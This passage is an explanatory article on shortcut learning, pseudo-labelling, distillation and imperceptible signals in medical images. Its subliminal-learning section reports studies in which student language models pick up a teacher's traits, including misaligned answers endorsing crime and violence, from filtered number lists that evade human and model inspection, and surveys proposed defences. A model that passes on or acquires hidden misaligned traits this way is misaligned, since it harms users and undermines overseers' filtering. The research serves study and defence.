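This experiment alone can't show that PubMedCLIP was at fault, because the classifier's own training data had the same confusion between source and diagnosis that misled the supervised COVID-19 networks. The researchers therefore also examined PubMedCLIP's representations directly, using BiLRP, an attribution method that divides the similarity of two images among pairs of patches, one from each image. This analysis needed no diagnostic labels. For the pairs of COVID-positive X-rays they show, the similarity came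 largely from lettering that appeared on both.

CLIP itself had the same weakness. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a classifier on its representations to distinguish eight kinds of truck. Some of the original photographs of garbage trucks had a logo in the lower left corner. When the researchers pasted a similar logo onto every test image, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, and 55.1% of the errors were other trucks labeled as garbage trucks. The logo barely affected classifiers built on SimCLR or on Barlow Twins, another method that matches altered copies of an image.

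In photographs of people holding fish, CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins all represented the person strongly and the fish hardly at all. CLIP focused on the face, and the other two on the body. The researchers built classifiers for 16 kinds of fish and tested them on images that contained people, reweighted so that the presence of a person was no longer a clue to the species. Accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% with SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% with Barlow Twins. With a network trained on labels, it fell only from 86.2% to 84.2%.

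The SimCLR figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because SimCLR's accuracy was just as low (78.4%) on fish photographed without people. The pattern of errors is better evidence. With SimCLR and Barlow Twins, over 70% of wrong answers named one of the six species that most often appear with people, compared with 55.4% for the supervised network.

### Better images, more missed defects

Kauffmann and colleagues also tested D2Neighbors, a distance-based detector of the kind described above. They used it to inspect photographs of bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. At first it missed 4% of the defective items. It missed 26% after the researchers replaced the software's crude method of shrinking the photographs with a better one that smooths away fine grain.

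The distance formula explains how cleaner pictures can do this. Suppose grain adds 60 to every image's score, a defect adds another 50, and the alarm goes off above 90. A defective item scores 110. If better resizing cuts the 60 from grain to 20, the same item scores 70 and passes inspection.

PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that compares patches of a trained network's representations, also got worse. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.85 on average and from 0.89 to 0.64 for toothbrushes.

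### Repairing the representation

The researchers repaired the underlying models instead of correcting each classifier separately. In CLIP, they deleted the few groups of early-layer units that responded most strongly to text. For the detectors, they blurred every image slightly, both during setup and in use.

| System | Measure | Before repair: original → changed images | After repair: original → changed images |
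|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trucks | Accuracy | 85.0% → 80.5% | 85.2% → 85.0% |
| D2Neighbors | F1 | 0.92 → 0.80 | 0.94 → 0.93 |
| PatchCore | F1 | 0.92 → 0.85 | 0.97 → 0.96 |

Blurring combined with the better resizing raised PatchCore's toothbrush score from 0.64 to 0.98, even though blurring might be expected to hide thin defects such as a bent bristle. The CLIP repair has a narrower margin for error. Deleting five groups of units gave the result in the table, but deleting 20 lowered accuracy to 81.2% with or without the logo. Kauffmann and colleagues reported no repair for PubMedCLIP or the fish classifiers. The fish classifiers may be harder to repair, because deleting their features for people would not create the missing features for fish.

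### Why the researchers blame the method

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these failures more to the learning methods than to the data. The fish were in the photographs, but the task did not require the network to represent them. When SimCLR crops a photograph of an angler twice, the person in the middle tends to appear in both crops, so the network can match the crops by the person alone. Text and faces similarly help CLIP match a picture with its caption. These features would still help if the networks were trained on more photographs of the same kind.

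The detectors provide a cleaner test, because the researchers could change the formula and keep the images the same. Using absolute instead of squared differences between pixels gives faint grain across the whole picture more weight relative to a small, sharp defect. With absolute differences, the F1 score fell from 0.93 to 0.74 after the change in resizing, a steeper drop than with squared differences. An earlier study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), had found that every detector it tested was sometimes right for the wrong reasons, and that these reasons differed between detectors. Combining the detectors reduced the problem.

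The comparison between CLIP and the other image models is less conclusive because CLIP differed in both its training pictures and its training method. The data also contributed to the classifier's reliance on logos, since it would have gained nothing by using them if they had been equally common on all kinds of truck.

A flaw in a representation can affect every system built on it. A simple classifier computes $f(x) = w \cdot \Phi(x) + \theta$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the representation and only $w$ and $\theta$ are learned in the new training. If $\Phi$ has discarded the information about the fish, no choice of $w$ can recover it. If $\Phi$ gives lettering large values, the weights on lettering also change faster at first, because the slope for each weight is proportional to the value it multiplies. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, reports in *How overlooked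 flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* that PubMedCLIP's reliance on text came from CLIP, and describes such models as a "single point of failure".

### What unlabelled data cannot determine

Even a better method could not be guaranteed to recover the real factors behind the images, such as an object's size and its brightness, and keep each one separate if it had only unlabelled data. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

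A set of pictures might show discs that vary in size, $a$, and brightness, $b$, where the two factors are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero. The mixed factors $u = (a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (a-b)/\sqrt{2}$ are then also independent and follow that same curve. A program given $u$ and $v$ can calculate $a$ and $b$ from them, so it can draw exactly the same pictures, equally often. It is therefore impossible to determine from any number of pictures which pair of factors produced them. A network that recovered $u$ and $v$ would fit the data perfectly, but changing only a disc's size would change both $u$ and $v$.

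The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors with a probability density, whether or not they follow bell curves. There are always infinitely many ways to mix every factor into every other while leaving the distribution of the data unchanged. A method needs built-in assumptions to select one set of factors, and those assumptions have to suit the data.

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels.

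The theorem does not rule out learning useful features from unlabelled data, or even recovering the true factors when the assumptions happen to fit or when extra information is available, such as the order of frames in a video. Radford's sentiment unit is compatible with the theorem, since the network's design may have favoured representing a feature in a single unit. The proof covers only independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for factors that depend on one another.

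### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Prediction tasks raise a similar problem because different internal methods can produce the same accurate forecasts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

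The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun and $r$ is the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas to fit data found a different formula for the network's predictions on each of five samples of solar systems. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't involve distance. When the researchers gave a simpler model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

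A light planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, so no network could work out the full force from the orbit alone, and this part of the test looks unfair. But Vafa and colleagues also tested predictions of the force's direction and relative size along each orbit, for which the planet's mass cancels out, and these were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose orbits do carry information about both masses, and the formula was again wrong. The odd formulas are weaker evidence than the poor predictions, because a formula search returns a formula even when the predictions are mostly noise.

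The same study suggests that such networks instead learn what they need for prediction. Vafa and colleagues took networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello and fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong, but it frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. A network can predict legal moves without telling apart two boards that allow the same moves.

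In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit network failed. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random starting representation, so neighbouring positions began as unrelated symbols. Even after training, the network had only a rough map of space. Liu and colleagues instead used plain coordinates and added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors would not build up.

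Their network still did not use Newton's method when it received 100 past positions. Its internal numbers encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). It seemed to be fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing the curve, much as Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. When the researchers gave it only the last two positions, the results reversed, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

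The equation of motion shows why. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$r(t+\Delta t) \approx 2r(t) - r(t-\Delta t) + \Delta t^2\, a(t)$$

where $a(t)$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With only two positions to work from, the network has everything in the formula except the acceleration, so it has to compute that.

This is a narrower success than learning Newton's law in full. Every orbit in Liu's data had a sun of the same strength, so the network never had to learn how the force depends on mass. The researchers also limited the network to two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's equations. The network given 100 positions made more accurate long-range predictions, so anyone choosing by prediction error would have picked that network, which fitted ellipses.

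## Semi-supervised training: learning from machine-made labels

A model cannot determine which factors produced a set of pictures from unlabelled pictures alone, however many it has, but a few labels can provide part of the answer. People have to supply those labels, which is slow and, for something like a medical scan, expensive. Semi-supervised training therefore relies on pseudo-labels, which the model generates itself, for most of the examples. Some pseudo-labels are wrong, so the model trains on its own errors.

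### Why unlabelled data can help

Suppose a network has reduced each photograph to a single number. The numbers for dogs follow a bell curve centred on −2 and those for wolves one centred on +2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and there are as many dogs as wolves. Only two photographs have labels, a dog at −1 and a wolf at +3. From these alone, a classifier might put the boundary halfway between them, at +1, and misclassify about 8% of new photographs, nearly all of them wolves. A few thousand unlabelled photographs would show that the numbers form two clusters with few values around 0, and putting the boundary there would reduce the error rate to 2.3%.

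This works if examples in the same cluster tend to share a label, which researchers call the cluster assumption. It fails when the clusters reflect something else. With pooled chest X-rays like those in the COVID-19 studies, a boundary through the gap might separate one hospital's images from another's instead of sick patients from healthy ones. Unlabelled collections can also contain things that belong to none of the classes, such as a fox among the dogs and wolves. According to *C-Score* (2026), methods that select examples by confidence work well when the unlabelled data come from the same distribution as the labelled data, but they depend on confident predictions being meaningful.

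### Pseudo-labels and FixMatch

Pseudo-labelling is the simplest way to use the clusters. The model predicts the probability of each class for every unlabelled example. If the highest probability reaches a threshold $\tau$, training uses that class as the label. Otherwise, training ignores the example for now. As the model improves, more examples pass the threshold.

FixMatch, a widely used version that Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, introduced, makes two copies of each unlabelled image. The first is only shifted slightly or flipped, and the model's prediction for it supplies the pseudo-label. The second is heavily distorted, and the model has to give the same answer for it. The loss on the unlabelled images is

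$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{b=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}(\max(q_b) \geq \tau)\; H(\hat{q}_b,\, p_b)$$

where $n$ is the number of unlabelled images in the step, $q_b$ is the list of class probabilities for the mild copy of image $b$, $\hat{q}_b$ is its most probable class, and $p_b$ is the list of probabilities for the distorted copy. $H$ is the cross-entropy loss, and the factor $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the image passes the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The full loss is $\ell_s + \lambda \ell_u$, where $\ell_s$ is the ordinary cross-entropy on the labelled images. In most of their experiments, Sohn and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.95 and $\lambda$ to 1, and used 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled images per step.

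The distorted copy gives the model a larger error to learn from. If the model gives a label a probability of 0.95, the error is only 0.05. On a copy with altered colours and a missing patch, the same model might give that label 0.6, which leaves an error of 0.4. When the researchers used mild alterations for both copies, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%.

With 250 labelled photographs, the full FixMatch method reached 94.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Plain pseudo-labelling reached only about 50% with the same number of labels. With 40 labels, FixMatch reached 88.61%.

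Sohn and colleagues also tried a single labelled photograph per class. Median accuracy was 78% when the ten labelled photographs were highly typical of their classes, but 10%, no better than guessing, when they were outliers. The unlabelled photographs and the algorithm were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the choice of labelled photographs.

### How a wrong label reinforces itself

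The threshold selects labels by the model's confidence, but a poorly calibrated model can assign as much confidence to its wrong labels as to its correct ones. *CoVar* (2026) reports that this remains a problem for current methods.

A classifier can add up the weights of the cues present in a photograph and convert the total into a probability of "dog". If an unlabelled photograph of a wolf contains ten cues and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.96, this passes the threshold and "dog" becomes the pseudo-label. The error is 0.04, so with a step size of 1, each of the ten weights rises by 0.04. This raises the total by 0.4 and the probability of "dog" to 0.973.

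A second photograph of a wolf shares eight of those cues. Its probability of "dog" starts at 0.93, just too low for it to receive a pseudo-label. One training step on the first photograph raises that probability to 0.948, and another raises it to 0.958. The second photograph is then also pseudo-labelled "dog", and training on it pushes the shared weights up further. If a person had labelled the first photograph "wolf", the error would have been 0.96, and the push would have been 24 times as strong in the opposite direction.

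*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) calls this confirmation bias. The researchers reduced it by including a minimum number of labelled examples in every batch and by training on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. In *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022), pseudo-labels from another source helped more when the researchers added them early, before the model had trained on many of its own mistakes.

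### Uneven gains

Average accuracy can hide who benefits. Zhu and colleagues, in *The Rich Get Richer* (2021), measured this with a benefit ratio for each class or group of people:

$$\text{benefit ratio} = \frac{a_{\text{semi}} - a_{\text{few}}}{a_{\text{all}} - a_{\text{few}}}$$

Here $a_{\text{few}}$ is the group's accuracy when the model trains on only the few labelled examples, $a_{\text{semi}}$ is its accuracy after semi-supervised training, and $a_{\text{all}}$ is what its accuracy would be if every example had a true label. For example, if a group's accuracy rises from 80% to 88%, and full labels would give 90%, the ratio is 0.8. If a group's accuracy drops from 50% to 47%, and full labels would give 80%, the ratio is −0.1.

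Zhu and colleagues found that groups that started with high accuracy tended to gain the most, and that some groups that started with low accuracy ended up worse off. This may be because, as with the wolves, a group that the first model handles badly gets worse pseudo-labels and therefore worse training data.

### What pseudo-labels do to shortcuts

In the earlier example, the intended cue was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 95%, and the classifier always gave the shortcut's answer. Suppose it now labels new data in which the shortcut is random. Every pseudo-label matches the shortcut. The intended cue still matches the true labels 90% of the time, but it matches the pseudo-labels only half the time, so a new model trained on them from zero gets no initial push to use it. The true labels would have shown that the shortcut is unreliable in the new data, but the pseudo-labels hide this.

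*Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) describes models trained to tell men from women in photographs. In the labelled set, all the women were blond and none of the men were. The unlabelled set included blond men and dark-haired women, but the models gave many of them the wrong pseudo-labels. Training on those labels suppressed features other than hair colour, and two of the models became less accurate. When the unlabelled photographs had the same skew as the labelled ones, the pseudo-labels were almost all correct and accuracy hardly changed.

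If the intended cue is instead the 95% one and the shortcut the 90% one, the same arithmetic removes the push towards the shortcut. In most of the experiments in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020), training on pseudo-labels from new data made models rely less on a shortcut and raised their accuracy. The exception was a set of coloured digits where colour matched the class 97% of the time in the labelled data. The first model got only 72% of the new digits right, and pseudo-labelling lowered that to 67%. A programmer who doesn't know which cue dominates the first model can't predict which of these outcomes will occur.

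### Distillation

Distillation also uses machine-made targets, training a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model, often because the student is smaller and needs less computation to run. It is distinct from semi-supervised training, although the two overlap when a separate model labels the unlabelled examples. In semi-supervised training, people's labels define the task and pseudo-labels cover the unlabelled examples, whereas in distillation the teacher supplies all the targets, so the student's training treats the teacher's mistakes as correct answers.

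*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes soft distillation, where the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, from hard distillation, where it trains only on the words the teacher produced. The probabilities carry extra information. In a 2015 experiment by Hinton and others, a student learned to recognise handwritten 3s even though the distillation data contained no 3s. A teacher's output for an 8 might include a small probability that the image is a 3, which gives the student some information about what a 3 looks like.

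That information concerns digits, but a 2026 study in Nature showed that a student model can also pick up traits from data that appear unrelated to those traits.

### Owls in the numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Their main experiment used GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model from OpenAI. To make a teacher, they gave the model a standing instruction (a system prompt) to love owls and think about them all the time. They had it continue lists of numbers 30,000 times, discarded every answer that broke the required format, and kept 10,000 of the rest at random. The remaining answers contained only digits, spaces and basic punctuation, 16 different characters in all.

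The student was a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano without the instruction. The researchers fine-tuned it on the teacher's numbers and then asked for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings. It answered "owl" 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The same happened, to varying degrees, with four other animals and five trees. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction, or from teachers instructed to love a different animal, had no such effect.

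In a second experiment, the researchers tested a more worrying trait. They used a teacher made by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code, which is known to cause misbehaviour well beyond code. They also removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 187 (the section of California's penal code on murder). A student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, and some of these answers endorsed crime and violence. The rate was 0% for the original GPT-4.1 and below 1% for students of two teachers fine-tuned on harmless code data. The effect was larger because the test questions asked for a short list of words, a format close to the training data.

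The researchers repeated this with written solutions to school mathematics problems. They kept only solutions that had correct answers and that another model had rated as harmless, which removed 56% of the misaligned teacher's solutions. The share of the student's answers that were misaligned still rose to about 8%.

### Looking for the signal

Cloud and colleagues tried several ways of finding the trait in the filtered data. They read through the most frequent outputs and saw no sign of it. They asked a language model to work out which trait the teacher had, and it did no better than chance. They also put training examples, up to the entire dataset, into the student's prompt instead of training on them, and the student's preferences didn't change.

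Someone who knows which numbers to count can still measure the signal. Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, identified numbers linked to each animal in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. For most animals, these numbers appeared more often in the data from that animal's teacher than in the other datasets, frequently enough to identify the animal. But nobody can recognize the animal just by looking at the numbers, so the pattern is imperceptible in the sense used earlier.

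In most cases, the trait passed only between copies of the same model. This suggests that the numbers had no hidden meaning, since any capable model should have been able to learn from it. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably affect Qwen2.5-7B, or the reverse. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, but an OpenAI developer has said that those two models started from the same weights.

A much smaller network shows the role of the starting weights more clearly. Cloud and colleagues built a classifier for handwritten digits with ten outputs for the digits and 50 spare outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher on digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student began with the same random weights as the teacher and learned to match only the teacher's spare outputs, on images of pure noise. It could then recognise handwritten digits with high accuracy, although it had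 never trained on a digit or a label. The method failed when the student and teacher began with different weights.

The spare outputs depend on the same hidden layers as the digit outputs. When the teacher learned digits, its hidden layers changed, which also shifted the spare outputs. To reproduce those shifts, the student had to change its own hidden layers in a similar way.

### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. The teacher and student start with the same weights $\theta_0$. The teacher takes one step of gradient descent on any differentiable loss $L_T$, such as one that rewards talking about owls, and moves to $\theta_0 + \varepsilon\Delta_T$, where $\Delta_T = -\nabla L_T(\theta_0)$. The student then takes one step towards the teacher's outputs on any inputs, using squared error or cross-entropy. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the student's step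 also lowers $L_T$, unless the two steps are perpendicular for every $\varepsilon$.

The reasoning is short for a network with a single output $f(x)$ and half the squared error as its loss. The teacher's output differs from the student's by about $\varepsilon\,\nabla f(x) \cdot \Delta_T$. That difference is the error that the student learns from, so the direction of its step is

$$\Delta_S \approx \varepsilon\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[(\nabla f(x) \cdot \Delta_T)\, \nabla f(x)\big]$$

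and therefore

$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T \approx \varepsilon\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[(\nabla f(x) \cdot \Delta_T)^2\big] \geq 0$$

A square can't be negative, so no choice of inputs sends the student the opposite way.

For example, let $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The teacher and student both start with weights of 0, and training moves the teacher's weights to 0.1 and 0.2. On the input (1, 1), the teacher then outputs 0.3 and the student outputs 0. With a step size of 0.1, both of the student's weights rise by 0.03, which brings them closer to the teacher's. On the input (2, −1), the teacher still outputs 0, so the student's weights don't change, because this input is perpendicular to the teacher's weight change of (0.1, 0.2).

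If the student and teacher start from different weights, most of the student's error comes from that initial difference. Correcting that part of the error pulls the student towards the teacher as it was before the teacher acquired the trait.

The theorem guarantees the direction of the student's change, but not that the change will be noticeable. The language-model experiments don't meet its conditions, because they involved many training steps on sampled and filtered text. The researchers also created the owl teacher by changing only the model's instructions, not its weights, although they got similar results from a teacher they had fine-tuned to prefer owls.

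### What carries the trait

Researchers have proposed several explanations for how the trait passes from teacher to student in language models. Zur and colleagues suggest that it passes through entangled tokens, whose probabilities rise together. A model has far more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its internal representation, so some unrelated tokens have to share directions, and raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087". A teacher told to love owls therefore produces "087" slightly more often, and a student that learns to produce "087" becomes more likely to produce "owl". Telling Qwen2.5-7B that it loved the number 23 raised its preference for cats from 1% to 90% without any training, which supports this explanation. But when the researchers kept the GPT-4.1 nano teacher from using improbable tokens, which should block many entangled ones, the success rate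 for "owl" fell only from 60% to about 28%.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes stronger evidence against this account. Schrodi and colleagues found that the trait still passed to the student when they excluded entangled tokens from training. They trace the signal to divergence tokens, the few positions in the data where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different next tokens. When they left those positions out of the loss, the effect disappeared.

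Divergence tokens show where the signal is but not why it makes a student like owls. Blank and colleagues find that the teacher's instruction acts much like adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal representation. A student trained on the teacher's numbers learns a similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it generated data eliminated nearly all of the effect, and resetting the student's representation along its own vector removed more than half. The vector also helps to predict which traits will transfer. For four of 16 animals, adding the vector directly to Qwen didn't change its stated preference, and none of those four preferences passed to a student. Some of the effect remains after the student's vector is removed, so Blank and colleagues don't consider this explanation complete.

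### An artefact of cheap fine-tuning?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on how people fine-tune. LoRA, a common way to save memory, leaves the original weight matrix $W_0$ alone and trains a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$, and it limits how complicated the change can be. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, rank 8 means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

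Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher instructed to love wolves. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers.

| LoRA rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers mentioning wolves | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

The best rank varied by animal (8 for cats, 64 for eagles), and the effect vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. These students trained with Qwen's standard system prompt, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." Testing without that prompt also weakened the effect, cutting the rate from 50.4% to 12.9% at rank 32.

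Blank and colleagues likewise found no effect from full fine-tuning in any of three models. They got the effect only with optimisers that scale the step separately for each weight, not with plain gradient descent. They also saw the effect in Llama 3.1, but Nief and colleagues did not.

Calling the whole phenomenon an "artefact" goes too far, because the digit classifier learned subliminally when all its weights were trained. But the results suggest that the trait is only one of several solutions a language model can find when it learns to imitate the numbers, and that the training set-up affects which one it finds. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can check whether the strong results with GPT-4.1 depend on LoRA. LoRA is widely used, so a problem confined to it would still matter.

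### How general it is, and what stops it

Replications have found the effect, but its strength varies by model and trait. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found a large effect in Qwen, a smaller one in Gemma and essentially none in Ministral, and preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in eight new kinds of training task. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that numbers from a teacher with one favourite colour could make the student favour related colours as well.

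Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the effect, so much of the signal lies in their order. Text is harder to shuffle without ruining it, and Blank and colleagues found that the trait still passes when the teacher rewords existing text instead of inventing its own. Having an unrelated model do the rewording might work better, because the signal seldom passes between unrelated models.

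Other defences act on the student. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and Fan (2026) limited how far the student's representation could move in the direction of a trait during training. This lowered the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of performance on the main task, but the method requires knowing which trait to guard against.

The trait may be easier to find in the student than in the data. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained models that handle both text and images on a teacher's number sequences. An image generator that used one of these students to interpret its prompts drew the teacher's favourite animal more often. The researchers could identify the trait in nearly every case by examining the weights of a single trained student, including traits that never appeared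 in the pictures.

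## Signals in the data that people cannot see

A language model produced the number lists that carried the preference for owls, but ordinary photographs and medical scans can also contain patterns that people do not see. A network can learn these patterns from ordinary labels.

### How a faint pattern can be reliable

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Suppose that in photographs of dogs each number averages 1 above or 1 below its usual value, in a fixed pattern, and that in photographs of cats the pattern is reversed. Each number also varies independently from picture to picture, with a standard deviation of 20. Guessing the animal from a single number would then be right only 52% of the time.

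A neuron can give each number a weight of +1 or −1 to match the arrangement. The small shifts then add up to 3,072, while the random variation grows only with the square root of the count, to about 1,109. The sign of the total gives the right animal 99.7% of the time, although no person would notice a shift of 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. Gradient descent can find these weights because each number predicts the right animal slightly more than half the time. In real photographs, neighbouring pixels vary together, so a pattern like this would be less reliable.

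### Sex in photographs of the retina

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The labels included age, blood pressure, smoking and sex. On new patients, the networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97. Their age predictions were off by 3.26 years on average, compared with 7.06 years for always guessing the mean age.

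The AUC for sex was the same in two very different test groups. One had 12,026 mostly white British volunteers, all photographed with the same type of camera. The other had 999 patients at American eye-screening clinics, mostly Hispanic and mostly diabetic, photographed with several types of camera. A quirk of one camera or population is therefore unlikely to explain the result. But the networks had trained on other patients from both sources, so neither group tested them on data from a new source.

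To locate the signal, the researchers trained separate, smaller networks that produce attention maps, which highlight the regions a network relies on. Eye doctors reviewed 100 images without knowing what each network was predicting. For sex, the maps mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The maps don't show how the disc differs between men and women, and the larger networks that scored 0.97 may have used other regions too.

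In 2023, Parsa Delavari and colleagues at the University of British Columbia used similar maps to identify 14 possible differences between male and female retinas. Five were confirmed in two more sets of images, including longer blood vessels and a darker area around the optic disc in male eyes. Ophthalmologists had guessed patients' sex at chance level, but they did significantly better after learning to look for the differences, so people can see at least part of this signal.

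### Race in X-rays

Researchers have had less success identifying the signal that lets networks predict a patient's race from X-rays. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) used three collections of chest X-rays, from about 209,000 patients, to train networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Black, white or Asian. The AUC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was between 0.97 and 0.99 within each collection, and between 0.91 and 0.98 when they tested a network on a collection it had not trained on. Networks could also tell Black from white patients in chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (0.81).

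Radiologists widely believe that they can't identify a patient's race from an X-ray, though the study did not measure how well they can. More direct evidence comes from X-rays that the researchers filtered to remove broad shapes and leave only fine texture, until radiologists could not tell that the pictures were X-rays. Networks trained on these pictures still predicted race well.

Gichoya and colleagues then tested the obvious explanations:

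| Possible explanation | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body build | Predict race from body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Disease | Predict race from diagnoses alone | 0.61 at most |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from these alone | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | Predict race from these alone | 0.65 at most |
| Bone density | Cap the brightness of the X-rays and retrain the network | 0.94 to 0.96 |

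None of these factors predicts race nearly as well as the image does. Hiding the brightest areas, where bone shows up, barely reduced the network's accuracy, and limiting the data to one hospital or one type of equipment also made little difference.

The signal was spread across the image. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that blacking out any one ninth of the image left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. That rules out a single giveaway such as the corner markers that the COVID-19 networks used. A network that saw only one ninth of the image reached an AUC of 0.87 or 0.88 when that piece came from the top row, and 0.60 to 0.75 when it came from the bottom row.

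A network trained on X-rays with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75, so the evidence for ruling out disease is weaker than the table suggests. This doesn't show that disease explains the difference, because balancing the data may have left fewer images to train on. Testing factors one at a time also can't rule out a combination of many weak cues, as in the example of the 3,072 numbers. Gichoya and colleagues accept that such a combination could be partly responsible.

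### What researchers have traced to the imaging process

Some of the race signal comes from how hospitals take and process X-rays. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a 2024 study by William Lotter that found view position, the direction from which the X-ray is taken, to be a major contributor. Staff usually X-ray patients from behind if they can stand and from the front if they are in bed. If the proportion of patients X-rayed in bed differs between racial groups, the view is a clue to race.

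Sutariya and Petersen also tested whether changing the image removes the signal. They trained networks to diagnose disease, froze them, and measured how well a new final layer could predict race from their representations. Cropping the X-rays to a box around the lungs lowered the AUC for race from 0.623 to 0.593 on images from another hospital, with almost no loss of diagnostic accuracy. Blacking out everything outside the lungs lowered it further, to 0.566, but made diagnosis less accurate. On images from the original hospital, neither change made much difference.

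Sutariya and Petersen's starting figure was already lower than the 0.80 to 0.86 found in a similar test of a network trained for diagnosis in the 2021 version of Gichoya's study. Sutariya and Petersen used only frontal views, one image per patient and random alterations during training. These choices may explain part of the difference, but the two studies also differed in other ways.

In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) reduced each x-ray to the percentage of pixels at each shade of grey. From these percentages, a program could distinguish Black patients from everyone else with an AUC of 0.77. The shades depend on the patient's build as well as the machine's settings and the image processing, so this result doesn't show whether the signal came from patients' bodies or from how the images were made.

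The same study contains the strongest evidence that something else is involved. The researchers used full images from a single scanner model, with a fixed voltage and a narrow range of exposure. A network still predicted race with an AUC of 0.99. The scanner was a mobile bedside unit, so view position probably explains little of that result.

Findings from other kinds of scan point more clearly to the organ's surroundings or to known differences between groups of patients. *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, a 2025 study of heart MRI, found that networks relied mostly on fat under the skin and on image artefacts. Accuracy stayed high when the researchers removed the heart from the images and fell when they cropped tightly around it. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that race predictions from ultrasound videos of the heart were less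 accurate and did not carry over well to other hospitals. The predictions seemed to rely on known differences between the patient groups.

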